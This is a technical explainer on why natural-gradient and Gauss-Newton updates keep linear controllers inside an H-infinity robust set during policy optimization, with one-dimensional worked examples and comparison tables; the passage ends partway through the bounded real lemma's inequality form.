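# Implicit regularization in policy optimization: why some learning updates keep a controller robust

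## Background: controllers, costs and the robustness bound

Implicit regularization in policy optimization is a property of some methods for training controllers. A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine or process into commands, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. Suppose an engineer has a controller that keeps a system stable even if the model used to design the controller is somewhat wrong, and wants to lower the running cost by adjusting the controller in many small steps. In general, those steps can reduce the controller's tolerance for model error until none is left. Two update rules, the natural policy gradient and the Gauss-Newton update, preserve the tolerance at every step of suitable size, although neither contains a check or correction to enforce it. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar,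 2019) defined this property for control and proved it for linear systems.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from trial and feedback, use the word "policy" for what control engineers call a controller. Policy optimization means improving the policy directly by changing its parameters to reduce the cost.

### A linear system and its gain

The theory starts from a system whose condition at time t is a list of numbers xₜ, the state (for a cart, say, position and velocity). The state moves according to

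xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

where uₜ is the control, wₜ is a disturbance such as wind or vibration, and the matrices A, B and D describe the physics. The controller is linear too: u = −Kx. The matrix K is the gain, and it is the only thing that training changes.

Putting the controller into the equation gives the closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₜ + Dwₜ. Without disturbances, each step multiplies the state by A − BK, and the state decays to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius ρ(A − BK), the largest magnitude among the matrix's eigenvalues, is below 1. A gain K with this property is called stabilizing.

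The later definitions are easier to check in one dimension. If A, B and D are all 1, the state moves to x + u + w and the closed loop multiplies it by 1 − K, so every K strictly between 0 and 2 is stabilizing. At K = 0 the controller does nothing and disturbances accumulate. At K = 1 it cancels the state in one step. At K = 1.9 it overshoots, so the state changes sign at every step and shrinks by only a tenth.

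### Average cost, and training as minimization

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the classical way to choose K. Each time step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets the price of being away from zero and R the price of control effort. If w is random noise, with zero mean, unit variance and no memory from step to step, the quantity to minimize is the long-run average cost per step, J(K). For a stabilizing gain it has a closed form, J(K) = Tr(PDDᵀ), in which P solves the Lyapunov equation

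P = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK).

The number xᵀPx is the total cost from state x onward if no further disturbance arrives. The equation splits that total into the cost of the present step and the cost of all later steps.

When A and B are known, standard algebra gives the best K directly. Policy gradient methods instead treat J as a function of K and reduce it step by step with the update K′ = K − η∇J(K), where ∇J(K) is the slope of the cost and η is the step size. This is less direct, but it is useful when A and B are unknown, because the slope can be estimated from costs observed in trial runs. K must also remain stabilizing, a constraint that does not appear in the formula, because the average cost is finite only for stabilizing gains. In several dimensions these gains form a nonconvex set, so the midpoint between two stabilizing gains may not be stabilizing.

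In the one-dimensional case, with Q = R = 1, the average cost is (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)). Its minimum is about 1.62, at K ≈ 0.62.

### The H-infinity norm and the small gain theorem

An average over random noise gives little information about the worst disturbance. To measure the worst case, control engineers combine the quantities that the cost penalizes into one output signal, zₜ = Cxₜ + Euₜ, and choose the matrices C and E so that the squared length of zₜ equals the step cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu (which makes Q = CᵀC). The closed loop then maps an input w to an output z, and this map is written T(K). The H-infinity norm, ‖T(K)‖∞, is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all nonzero disturbances of finite energy, where energy is the sum of squares over time and size is the square root of energy.

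The same number has a reading in terms of frequency. A stable linear system answers a steady sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, amplified by some factor that depends on the frequency and, with several inputs, on the direction. The H-infinity norm is the highest point of that curve:

‖T(K)‖∞ = max over ω of σ_max(T(K) at frequency ω),

where σ_max is the largest singular value, the matrix version of an amplification factor. The average LQR cost comes from the same response. It is the square of the H2 norm, which averages squared amplification over all frequencies and directions. A design can therefore have a low average and still have a tall, narrow peak.

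The peak matters mostly because models are wrong. Suppose a spring is softer than the engineer believed. The missing force enters the equations just as a disturbance would, except that it depends on what the system is doing. One can represent such an error as an additional stable system Δ, which takes z as its input and feeds its output back in as w. A signal travelling round this loop gets amplified by at most ‖T(K)‖∞ on one leg and by at most the gain of Δ on the other. If the product is below 1, the signal fades with every round. George Zames turned this observation into the small gain theorem in 1966, and for a robustness bound γ it reads

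‖T(K)‖∞ < γ and ‖Δ‖ < 1/γ ⟹ the loop that includes Δ is stable.

A smaller γ is therefore a stricter requirement on the controller, and a controller that meets it tolerates larger errors. The guarantee is conservative because it covers every stable Δ of the permitted size, and many larger errors would also do no harm.

The robust set contains all gains that pass both tests:

𝒦 = {K : ρ(A − BK) < 1 and ‖T(K)‖∞ < γ}.

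In the one-dimensional case, the LQR optimum, which is the gain with the lowest average cost, is K ≈ 0.62 and has a norm of 1.90. If the engineer asks for γ = 1.6, the robust set runs from about K = 0.80 to K = 1.08 and excludes the LQR optimum.

### Why low average cost does not bring robustness

For a while in the 1970s, there was reason to hope that optimal controllers would automatically be robust. In continuous time, an LQR controller that measures the whole state stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if the loop's phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. The guarantees are weaker for controllers that act at fixed intervals, and approach the continuous ones as the interval shrinks. But most real controllers have only some noisy measurements. The standard remedy was to estimate the state with a Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for linear systems with Gaussian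 noise, and apply the LQR gain to the estimate. This combination, called the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, is optimal, as are both of its parts.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what stability margins the combination is sure to have. His abstract consists of three words: "There are none." The proof is a single example, an unstable system with two states and one input. Doyle let the true strength of the input differ from the modelled strength by a factor m, of which the filter knows only the nominal value 1, and worked out when the closed loop can be stable. Two coefficients of its characteristic polynomial have to be positive, and this confines m to the interval

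1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

Here f grows with the weight that the cost puts on the state, and d grows with the intensity of the noise that drives the system. As both grow, the interval shrinks toward 1 from both sides, and an arbitrarily small modelling error can destabilize an optimal controller. Doyle added that engineers had often raised these two quantities believing that this would make a design less sensitive.

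Forty years later, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the margins for a discrete-time version. The optimal controller keeps the system stable only while the system's gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value, so an increase of a tenth of a percent makes it unstable. The phase margin is 0.07 degrees. They then searched for a controller by policy search, taking 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. The best result had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and gain margins of 0.9633 to 1.0109, which are somewhat wider but still too narrow to be useful in practice. They computed costs and gradients exactly, so estimation noise cannot explain the fragility, which the objective did not penalize.

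Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a stabilizing linear controller. Applied to variants of Doyle's example, the bound shows that some fragile problems also need a lot of data.

The gains in the robust set literature are not necessarily as brittle as Doyle's controller. A controller u = −Kx uses the full state and keeps the classical LQR margins when K is optimal in continuous time. Those margins cover changes of gain and phase at the control input, but they do not guarantee an H-infinity norm below a chosen γ, as the one-dimensional case showed with full state measurement and no filter, so an engineer who needs a particular bound has to include it in the design problem.

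### Mixed design and the cost matrix

Mixed H2/H-infinity control, mixed design for short, does this. It goes back to work by Bernstein and Haddad in 1989 and by Khargonekar and Rotea in 1991, and it minimizes an upper bound on average cost over the robust set. The version at the centre of the discrete-time theory in Zhang and colleagues is

minimize J(K) = −γ² log det(I − γ⁻²P_K DDᵀ) over K in 𝒦.

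The cost matrix P_K plays the part that P played for LQR, but it solves a Riccati equation in place of the Lyapunov equation:

P_K = CᵀC + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀ P̃_K (A − BK), with
P̃_K = P_K + P_K D(γ²I − DᵀP_K D)⁻¹DᵀP_K.

The two equations differ only in how they count future cost, where P̃_K replaces the P_K of the LQR equation. P̃_K is P_K plus a term for the cost that a worst-case disturbance could add. This term vanishes as γ grows, which recovers the LQR equation. It becomes very large when γ is small enough that DᵀP_K D comes close to γ²I in some direction.

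The extra term makes the equation nonlinear in P_K, and unlike the Lyapunov equation, it may have no usable solution even when K is stabilizing. By the bounded real lemma, a standard result in robust control, a stabilizing gain K has norm below γ exactly when the Riccati equation has a solution P_K ⪰ 0 for which I − γ⁻²DᵀP_K D is positive definite and the matrix (I − γ⁻²P_K DDᵀ)⁻ᵀ(A − BK) is stable. P_K therefore gives the cost of a gain and certifies its robustness, without a search over frequencies for the peak.

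It is easy to see why the logarithm bounds the average cost from above. Write X for P_K DDᵀ and expand:

−γ² log det(I − γ⁻²X) = Tr(X) + Tr(X²)/(2γ²) + …

Every term in the series is nonnegative, and the first is at least as large as the LQR cost because P_K includes the additional penalty. Other versions of mixed design use Tr(P_K DDᵀ) alone or a third, similar expression. All of them approach the ordinary average cost as γ goes to infinity.

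For the one-dimensional system with γ = 1.6, solving the equations gives a best gain of K ≈ 0.88. The table lists it alongside the gain with the lowest average cost and the gain with the lowest peak.

| Gain K | Average cost | H-infinity norm | Model error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (LQR optimum) | 1.62 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.88 (mixed design, γ = 1.6) | 1.79 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 (lowest norm) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

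In this example, mixed design raises the average cost by about 11% and brings the norm safely under the bound. However, it minimizes a logarithmic cost that only loosely approximates the average cost. At the chosen gain, the logarithmic cost is 3.38, nearly twice the true average.

In general, how much a robust design raises the average cost depends on the system. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the extra average cost that a controller designed for level γ incurs when only random noise is present. The upper and lower bounds both scale as γ⁻⁴, so halving γ raises them sixteenfold. The upper bound is small when the control can easily push the state in every direction. The lower bound is large when disturbances strongly excite some mode of the LQR closed loop.

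Mixed design is harder than LQR for a training method. The robust set can be nonconvex, as the stabilizing set can. The cost may also stay finite up to the edge of the robust set, so an update can lower the cost and still move the controller out of the set.

### Risk-sensitive control as a special case

The logarithmic cost looks odd until one meets it from another direction. An engineer may have no interest in model error and simply dislike variable costs. Linear exponential quadratic Gaussian control, or LEQG, which Jacobson introduced in 1973, expresses this dislike by averaging an exponential of the cost. With c for the cost of one step and β for the strength of the aversion, the objective is

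J = lim (1/T) · (2/β) · log E exp((β/2) Σ c(xₜ, uₜ)),

with the sum running over T steps and T going to infinity. The exponential gives expensive runs extra weight, and an expansion around β = 0 makes the weight visible:

J ≈ lim (1/T) · (E Σ c(xₜ, uₜ) + (β/4) · Var Σ c(xₜ, uₜ)).

The first term is the LQR cost. The second penalizes variance if β is positive and rewards it if β is negative, though the negative case is of less practical interest.

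Zhang and colleagues showed that this objective has the closed form −(1/β) log det(I − βP_K W) under a gain K, where W is the noise covariance. Substituting β = γ⁻² and W = DDᵀ gives the mixed design cost and the same Riccati equation. In the one-dimensional case, γ = 1.6 corresponds to β ≈ 0.39.

The risk-averse cost also imposes the robustness bound implicitly, so an engineer who trains a controller with it is working under an H-infinity constraint, whether or not robustness was the aim. If a Gaussian variable x has variance s², the mean of exp(βx²/2) is infinite once βs² reaches 1. Similarly, the control objective becomes infinite if the closed loop amplifies noise too strongly. Glover and Doyle showed in 1988 that the admissible gains are the stabilizing ones with ‖T(K)‖∞ < 1/√β, which is the robust set for γ = 1/√β.

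### What "implicit regularization" means here, and elsewhere

A training method for mixed design produces a sequence of gains K₀, K₁, K₂, …. Zhang and colleagues call the method regularized if every gain lies in the robust set 𝒦, and implicitly regularized if this holds without projection, which moves a gain outside 𝒦 back to a nearby point in the set. Since this includes K₀, the method must start from a robust controller, whose robustness it then preserves. The definition does not guarantee that the gains approach the optimum, which requires a separate proof. The property also depends on the problem, so a method that has it for mixed design may lack it for another task.

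The term *implicit regularization* came from statistical estimation. *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied several problems, including phase retrieval and matrix completion. Phase retrieval means recovering an unknown vector from the squares of linear measurements, without their signs, as in X-ray crystallography. Matrix completion means filling in a large table with a simple structure, such as film ratings, from a few of its entries. Gradient descent did well on both in practice, but much of the existing theory relied on safeguards that trimmed the gradient, penalized certain solutions or projected each iterate onto a safe set.

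Ma and colleagues traced the difficulty in phase retrieval to the shape of the cost function near the solution. With n unknowns, the curvature in a small ball around the solution can be of order n in some directions, and standard theory then allows only steps of order 1/n. In a smaller region, where points are not too closely aligned with any single measurement vector, the curvature is at most of order log n and much larger steps are safe. The safeguards had kept the iterates in that region. In simulations with n from 20 to 1,000 and a fixed step size, the iterates of plain gradient descent never left the region and reached a relative error of 10⁻⁵ within about 200 iterations. Ma and colleagues also proved that, for random measurements and a suitable starting point, the iterates stay in the region with high probability.

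Control researchers adopted this idea in a setting where leaving the good region has worse consequences. In phase retrieval, an iterate that leaves it may no longer converge quickly, whereas a gain that leaves the robust set loses its robustness guarantee. If the controller is running on a real machine while it learns, the next model error may then make the machine fail. Given exact gradients and a suitable step size, the theorem for mixed design holds with certainty, while the one for phase retrieval holds with high probability.

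In most of machine learning, "implicit regularization" means that the training algorithm favors certain solutions even though the objective does not. For example, infinitely many pairs solve the equation a + b = 2, but gradient descent on the squared error, started from a = b = 0, ends at a = b = 1, the solution closest to the origin. The objective has no term that favors small numbers. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied a more complex problem, in which many matrices fit the data perfectly and gradient descent works on the factors of the matrix. With small steps and a start near zero, it reached solutions with a low nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), and these often reconstructed the hidden matrix well. They conjectured that, in the limit of small steps and a start near zero, gradient descent finds the matrix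 with the lowest nuclear norm among those that fit the data, and they proved this for measurement matrices that commute.

That conjecture does not hold in general. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) constructed counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* and argued that gradient descent from a vanishingly small starting point behaves like a greedy search for low-rank solutions. The term "implicit regularization" is still used in a broader sense. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a preference over solutions that arises from the algorithm, the starting point, the parameterization and the optimization path, with no penalty in the objective. Many authors call this "implicit bias" instead. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) uses that term throughout, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent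 on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats the two as synonyms.

In machine learning, implicit regularization concerns which solution training reaches when several are equally good. Control theory uses the term for a property of every gain produced during training, including those before the optimum. Under a mild controllability condition, which LEQG satisfies automatically, mixed design has only one optimal gain, so the machine-learning sense does not apply. Each earlier gain could still be unsafe to run, and the shape of the cost determines how hard it is to establish whether it is safe.

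## Why a falling cost protects stability but not robustness

In ordinary LQR, it is easy to show that the controller stays stable during training. The cost rises to infinity as a gain approaches the edge of the stabilizing set, so a method that keeps lowering the cost in small steps never gets near that edge. In mixed design, the cost can still be moderate at the gain where the robustness guarantee ends, so a method can lower the cost and still lose the guarantee.

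### How the LQR cost keeps gains stabilizing

Fazel, Ge and colleagues proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) that policy gradient methods reach the best LQR gain from any stabilizing start, although the problem is nonconvex. The proof was difficult partly because the cost becomes infinite where A − BK becomes unstable. Standard convergence proofs assume a smooth cost, meaning one that stays below some quadratic curve, but a quadratic curve is finite at every finite gain.

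The same feature protects stability, as Bu, Mesbahi and colleagues (2019), in *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods*, made explicit. They showed that the LQR cost is coercive, meaning that it grows to infinity as the gain nears the edge of the stabilizing set or becomes infinitely large. Their proof rests on two lower bounds. In the notation used here, with λ_min for the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix and ‖K‖² for the sum of the squared entries of K, they are

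J(K) ≥ λ_min(DDᵀ) · λ_min(Q) / (1 − ρ(A − BK)²),

J(K) ≥ λ_min(DDᵀ) · λ_min(R) · ‖K‖².

The first bound comes from a geometric series. If the slowest-decaying part of the state shrinks by a factor ρ at each step, its square shrinks by ρ², and the squares sum to 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without bound as ρ approaches 1. The second bound holds because a large gain makes the control penalty large from the first step.

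Both bounds are useless if one of their eigenvalues is zero, so the noise has to push the state in every direction and the cost has to penalize every direction. Bu and colleagues, who used starting states instead of continuing noise, described what can otherwise go wrong. If a system has two independent parts, one that settles and one that diverges, and every trial starts with the diverging part at exactly zero, that part stays at zero. The cost is then finite, and the trials don't reveal the instability. Bu and colleagues therefore summed the cost over starting states that together cover all directions. Fazel and colleagues drew the starting state at random, which has the same effect if the draws cover all directions.

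Coercivity gives a safety guarantee through the level sets of the cost. The level set of a starting gain K₀ contains every gain whose cost is no higher than J(K₀). Because the cost is continuous and coercive, this set is compact, meaning bounded and containing its boundary. It also lies inside the stabilizing set, at least some distance δ > 0 from every unstable gain.

On a compact set of stabilizing gains, the slope of the cost is bounded, so a small enough step size η keeps every step from the level set of K₀ no longer than δ. The next gain, K₁, is then stabilizing. The curvature is bounded too, so a small enough η also guarantees that the cost falls, which puts K₁ in the level set of K₀. The level set of K₁ is contained in that of K₀, so it is at least as far from instability, and the same δ and η work for every later step.

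Bu and colleagues used a version of this argument to derive an explicit step size for gradient descent. They followed the straight line from K along the negative gradient. The line must leave the level set before it reaches an unstable gain, and the cost at the exit equals its starting value. They calculated a step length up to which the cost must stay strictly below that value, so the line cannot leave the level set within that length.

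The step still has to be small enough for the starting point. In the one-dimensional system of the earlier examples, the LQR cost at K = 0.1 is 5.32 and its slope is about −49. A gradient step with η = 0.01 gives K ≈ 0.59, close to the optimum, but η = 0.05 gives K ≈ 2.57, which is unstable. At K = 0.01 the slope is about −5,000, and even η = 0.01 puts the gain far outside the stabilizing set. This is why the constant step size that Fazel and colleagues allowed for gradient descent depends on the cost of the initial gain.

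The level-set argument applies to every method that moves in a descent direction with suitable steps, because the protection follows from the cost. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the protection "algorithm-agnostic" and do not credit it to the algorithm.

Other researchers have used the argument for related problems. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses the level sets in the same way to show that LQR iterates are stable, and *Policy Gradient-based Algorithms for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) shows that the cost is coercive in continuous time. *Hidden Star-Convexity in Policy Optimization for Gain-Scheduled LQR* (2026) covers controllers whose gain varies with a measured operating condition.

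In domain randomization, an engineer draws several possible models of the system and minimizes the average cost over them. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) shows that this average is also coercive. If a gain comes close to destabilizing any one of M models, the cost for that model grows without limit, and so does the average, which is at least 1/M of that cost. A falling average therefore protects stability on every model in the sample. This comes close to robustness, but it does not by itself cover models outside the sample. The H-infinity bound covers every model error up to a certain size.

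### Where the argument breaks in mixed design

Fazel and colleagues listed how to understand robustness without a model as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues studied the robustness bound and found that none of the three usual mixed design costs is coercive in discrete time. They found the same for Tr(P_K DDᵀ), which is usually the only mixed design cost in continuous time.

The reason lies in the equation that evaluates a gain. For LQR this is the Lyapunov equation, which is linear in P. In the one-dimensional system it reads

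P · (1 − (1 − K)²) = 1 + K².

As K approaches the edge of the stabilizing set, the factor multiplying P shrinks to zero, so P, which here equals the cost, grows without limit. At the edge, the equation has no usable solution and the cost is infinite.

Mixed design uses a Riccati equation, which is quadratic. With γ = 3, a looser bound than the 1.6 of the earlier example, the equation for the same system becomes

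P² − (1 + 18K − 8K²) · P + 9(1 + K²) = 0.

A quadratic equation can lose its real solutions while both are finite. At K = 0.67 the solutions are about 1.67 and 7.8, and the smaller one is the cost matrix P_K (a single number here). As K decreases, the solutions approach each other. They are 2.76 and 3.68 at K = 0.36, and they merge at 3.18 when K reaches 0.354. Below that gain the equation has no real solution, so there is no P_K from which to compute a cost.

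The merging point is the edge of the robust set. For this system the H-infinity norm is

‖T(K)‖∞ = √(1 + K²) / (1 − |1 − K|),

and within the stabilizing range the quadratic equation has two distinct real solutions exactly when this norm is below 3. Setting the norm equal to 3 and solving for K gives the two edges, K = 1/√8 ≈ 0.354 and K = (18 − √44)/8 ≈ 1.421. The robust set therefore covers about half of the stabilizing gains.

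To find the cost at an edge, note that the two solutions of the quadratic multiply to 9(1 + K²). Where they coincide, each is 3√(1 + K²). Since the norm is 3 there, this equals 9(1 − |1 − K|). The logarithmic cost of mixed design is −γ² ln(1 − P_K/γ²) in one dimension, and with γ² = 9 it tends to

−9 ln|1 − K|

at the edge. This is about 3.93 on the left and 7.79 on the right.

The certificate from the bounded real lemma requires that 1 − P_K/9 is positive and that the ratio (1 − K)/(1 − P_K/9) has magnitude below 1. This ratio describes how the state evolves under the worst disturbance. At the left edge, 1 − K and 1 − P_K/9 are both 0.646, so the ratio is 1. The second condition therefore fails, and the state no longer decays under that disturbance. The cost stays finite there because it depends only on 1 − P_K/9, which is still well above zero.

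The simplest of the three costs, Tr(P_K DDᵀ), is not coercive. Every robust gain satisfies DᵀP_K D < γ²I, so this cost is always less than γ² times the number of disturbance inputs and cannot rise to infinity at the edge of the robust set. In the one-dimensional system, it never exceeds 9.

Zhang and colleagues checked the result on a different one-dimensional system, with A = 2.75, B = 2, D² = 0.01 and γ = 0.2101. As K approaches the edge at K ≈ 1.2573, P_K tends to 3.3752 and the logarithmic cost tends to about 0.06. These examples show that the mixed design cost can stay finite at the edge, so the LQR argument does not work for mixed design. In other mixed design problems, the cost may still rise to infinity along some or all of the edge.

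### The two landscapes

The table compares the two costs for the one-dimensional system with γ = 3. The mixed design cost listed at the edges of the robust set is a limiting value, because the edges violate the strict bound.

| Gain K | LQR cost | H-infinity norm | Mixed design cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (edge of stability) | infinite | infinite | undefined |
| 0.10 | 5.32 | 10.05 | undefined |
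| 0.354 (edge of robust set) | 1.93 | 3.00 | 3.93 |
| 0.67 (mixed design optimum) | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.26 |
| 1.40 | 3.52 | 2.87 | 5.74 |
| 1.421 (edge of robust set) | 3.67 | 3.00 | 7.79 |
| 1.90 | 24.26 | 21.47 | undefined |
| 2 (edge of stability) | infinite | infinite | undefined |

The LQR cost is lowest at K ≈ 0.62 and grows without bound as K approaches 0 or 2. The mixed design cost covers a narrower range of K and is lowest at K ≈ 0.67. It also rises toward both ends of its range, but only to finite values, and its value at the left end is about half that at the right.

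Suppose training starts at K = 1.4. This gain is robust, with a norm of 2.87, and both costs fall as K decreases from there. If a step under the LQR cost is too long, K passes the optimum and the cost rises again, reaching its starting value of 3.52 at K ≈ 0.158. A step that does not raise the cost therefore cannot end within 0.158 of the stability boundary at K = 0.

Mixed design has no such buffer. The cost at K = 1.4 is 5.74, and every robust gain to its left has a lower cost, even near the edge of the robust set, where the cost is 3.93. The level set of K = 1.4 therefore extends to that edge, and the gap δ is zero. A step slightly past the edge, to K = 0.34, leaves the robust set because the norm there is 3.11. The same step lowers the average cost from 3.52 to 1.98, so an engineer who watched only average performance would see an improvement.

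One can define the mixed design cost as infinite outside the robust set, as its risk-averse interpretation suggests. A step out of the set then no longer lowers the cost, and an engineer who evaluates each new gain exactly can reject that step. But the cost now jumps from 3.93 to infinity at the edge of the set, with no high finite values in between, so the engineer loses the advance guarantee that a step of fixed size will stay inside.

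In this example, the LQR argument fails only for starting gains between about 1.309 and 1.421, roughly a tenth of the robust set. Gains between 0.354 and about 1.309 have a mixed design cost below 3.93, so their level sets do not reach either edge and the argument still works. A theorem that covers every robust starting gain has to include the gains above 1.309, and without a model an engineer may not know whether training starts from one of them.

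As the robustness requirement weakens, the cost at the edge of the robust set rises. In the one-dimensional system, the left edge lies at K = 1/√(γ² − 1), and the cost there is roughly γ for large γ. It is 3.93 for γ = 3, 10.6 for γ = 10 and 30.5 for γ = 30. As γ goes to infinity, the edge moves to 0 and the cost there becomes infinite, as in LQR.

### Why the obvious remedies are difficult

If the cost does not keep the gains robust, the training method could add a step that does, such as projecting them back onto the robust set. This is trivial in one dimension, because the set is an interval. In several dimensions the set can be nonconvex, and then finding the nearest point in it can be a hard optimization problem.

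Zhang and colleagues gave a three-state example in which A, B, Q and R are identity matrices and DDᵀ is 0.01 times the identity. Two of the gains they chose have norms of 0.435 and 0.701. The gain halfway between them is still stabilizing, but its norm is 1.658. For any γ between 0.701 and 1.658, both gains are robust but their midpoint is not.

The constraint is also hard to work with because, in general, no simple formula converts a bound on the peak of the frequency response into limits on the entries of K. If A and B are unknown, as they often are in reinforcement learning, the engineer cannot even calculate that response.

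Backtracking avoids the search for a nearest point. It tries a step and, if the new gain lies outside the robust set or does not lower the cost enough, shortens the step and tries again. The usual version is the Armijo rule, which requires the cost to fall by a set fraction of the decrease predicted from the slope. Since the robust set is open, a short enough step always stays inside, so backtracking can preserve robustness. However, the mixed design cost is not smooth at the edge of the set, where its slope can grow without limit, and the permitted steps may become shorter and shorter. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method may then fail to converge in any finite number of iterations. Backtracking also needs a test of whether each trial gain is robust, and on a real machine without a model, that could mean running a controller that is not robust.

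Another approach is to use the H-infinity norm itself as the cost. The survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) reports that this norm is coercive over the stabilizing set, and that its level sets are compact and stay a positive distance from the unstable gains. Each level set contains exactly the gains that meet a particular robustness bound, so a method that never increases the norm preserves any bound that its initial gain satisfied.

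However, the norm has kinks, as *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (2022) emphasizes in its comparison with mixed design. In the one-dimensional system, the kink is at the optimum, K = 1, where the slope jumps from −0.71 to 2.12. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step would keep jumping back and forth across it. The survey describes Goldstein's method, which uses the slopes near the current gain to choose a direction and shortens its steps over time. The method keeps every gain stabilizing and converges to the lowest possible norm.

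Minimizing the norm solves a different problem, since an engineer who needs a norm below 3 may not need the lowest possible norm. In the example, minimizing the norm gives K = 1 and an average cost of 2.00. Mixed design with γ = 3 gives an average cost of 1.63, about a fifth less, and its norm is 1.79, well below 3.

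## How natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps stay in the robust set

In mixed design, lowering the cost does not keep a gain robust, so the update rule has to. Zhang and colleagues showed that the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates do this. From any gain in the robust set, however close to the edge, one step of suitable length leads to another gain in the set. The proof uses the cost matrix P_K, which certifies that the current gain is robust and, after a small change, that the next gain is too.

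### The three updates

The slope of the logarithmic cost is a product of two matrices:

∇J(K) = 2E_KΔ_K, with E_K = G_K K − BᵀP̃_K A and G_K = R + BᵀP̃_K B.

E_K compares the gain K with the best gain for a single time step, which minimizes the penalty on current control effort plus the penalty on the next state defined by P̃_K. This best gain is G_K⁻¹BᵀP̃_K A, and E_K is zero exactly when K equals it. G_K is the curvature of this one-step problem, so it is large when control effort is heavily penalized or when control strongly affects a heavily penalized state.

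Δ_K weights the directions of the state. Let M_K = (I − γ⁻²P_K DDᵀ)⁻ᵀ(A − BK), the matrix from the bounded real lemma that describes how the state evolves under the worst disturbance. Then

Δ_K = Σₜ M_Kᵗ D(I − γ⁻²DᵀP_K D)⁻¹Dᵀ (M_Kᵀ)ᵗ,

with the sum running from t = 0 to infinity. Δ_K is large in directions that disturbances excite strongly and in which the state decays slowly.

The three updates keep different parts of this product:

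- Ordinary: K′ = K − 2ηE_KΔ_K
- Natural: K′ = K − 2ηE_K
- Gauss-Newton: K′ = K − 2ηG_K⁻¹E_K

The natural gradient removes Δ_K, so the step no longer depends on which states the disturbances excite. Gauss-Newton also removes the curvature G_K, and with η = 1/2 it replaces K with the best one-step gain, G_K⁻¹BᵀP̃_K A. This is policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a controller and choosing the best response to that evaluation. Zhang and colleagues took all three updates from the work on LQR and replaced P_K with P̃_K. The survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* relates the natural gradient to slopes on curved surfaces (Riemannian manifolds) and classes Gauss-Newton as a quasi-Newton method, which rescales the slope by an approximation of the curvature.

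The one-dimensional system with γ = 3 shows what the rescaling does near the edge of the robust set, which lies at K ≈ 0.354. The last three columns give the amount that each update multiplies by −η.

| Gain K | Δ_K | Ordinary | Natural | Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −0.39 |
| 0.400 | 3.6 | −10.0 | −2.7 | −0.69 |
| 0.360 | 9.8 | −42.8 | −4.4 | −0.88 |
| 0.354 | 37.1 | −196 | −5.3 | −0.94 |

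In one dimension, Δ_K is a geometric series with ratio M_K², and M_K reaches 1 at the edge. The slope of the cost therefore grows without limit near the edge, although the cost stays finite. All of this growth comes from Δ_K, while E_K tends to about −2.83, so the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps stay moderate up to the edge.

With a single state and a single control, Δ_K is a positive number, and the three updates differ only in length. With several states, multiplying by Δ_K also changes the step's direction.

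### The one-step theorem

Suppose K lies in the robust set. Zhang and colleagues proved that K′ lies in it as well if the step size satisfies

- η ≤ 1/(2‖G_K‖) for the natural gradient,
- η ≤ 1/2 for Gauss-Newton,

where ‖G_K‖ is the largest singular value of G_K. Since K′ is again a robust gain, the theorem applies to the next step too, and by induction to the whole run. That is implicit regularization as defined for control.

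Neither limit depends on the distance from K to the edge of the set. The Gauss-Newton limit is the same for every system and gain. The natural gradient limit depends on the gain through G_K, and in the one-dimensional system it is 0.127 at K = 0.40.

The step-size limits are even simpler in continuous time. The natural gradient step becomes K′ = K − 2η(RK − BᵀP_K), and η can be as large as 1/(2‖R‖), which depends only on the control penalty R. The Gauss-Newton limit is again 1/2.

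### Two inequalities in place of a frequency response

The bounded real lemma has a second form, which uses inequalities and is easier to apply to a new gain. A stabilizing gain L has a norm below γ exactly when some positive definite matrix P satisfies two conditions:

γ²I − DᵀPD ≻ 0 (disturbance condition),

(A − BL)ᵀP̃(A − BL) − P + CᵀC + LᵀRL ≺ 0 (energy condition).

Here P̃ is formed from P as in the Riccati equation. The notation ≻ 0 means positive definite, and ≺ 0 means negative definite. The energy condition is the Riccati equation of mixed design with the equals sign replaced by an inequality, so many matrices P can satisfy it.

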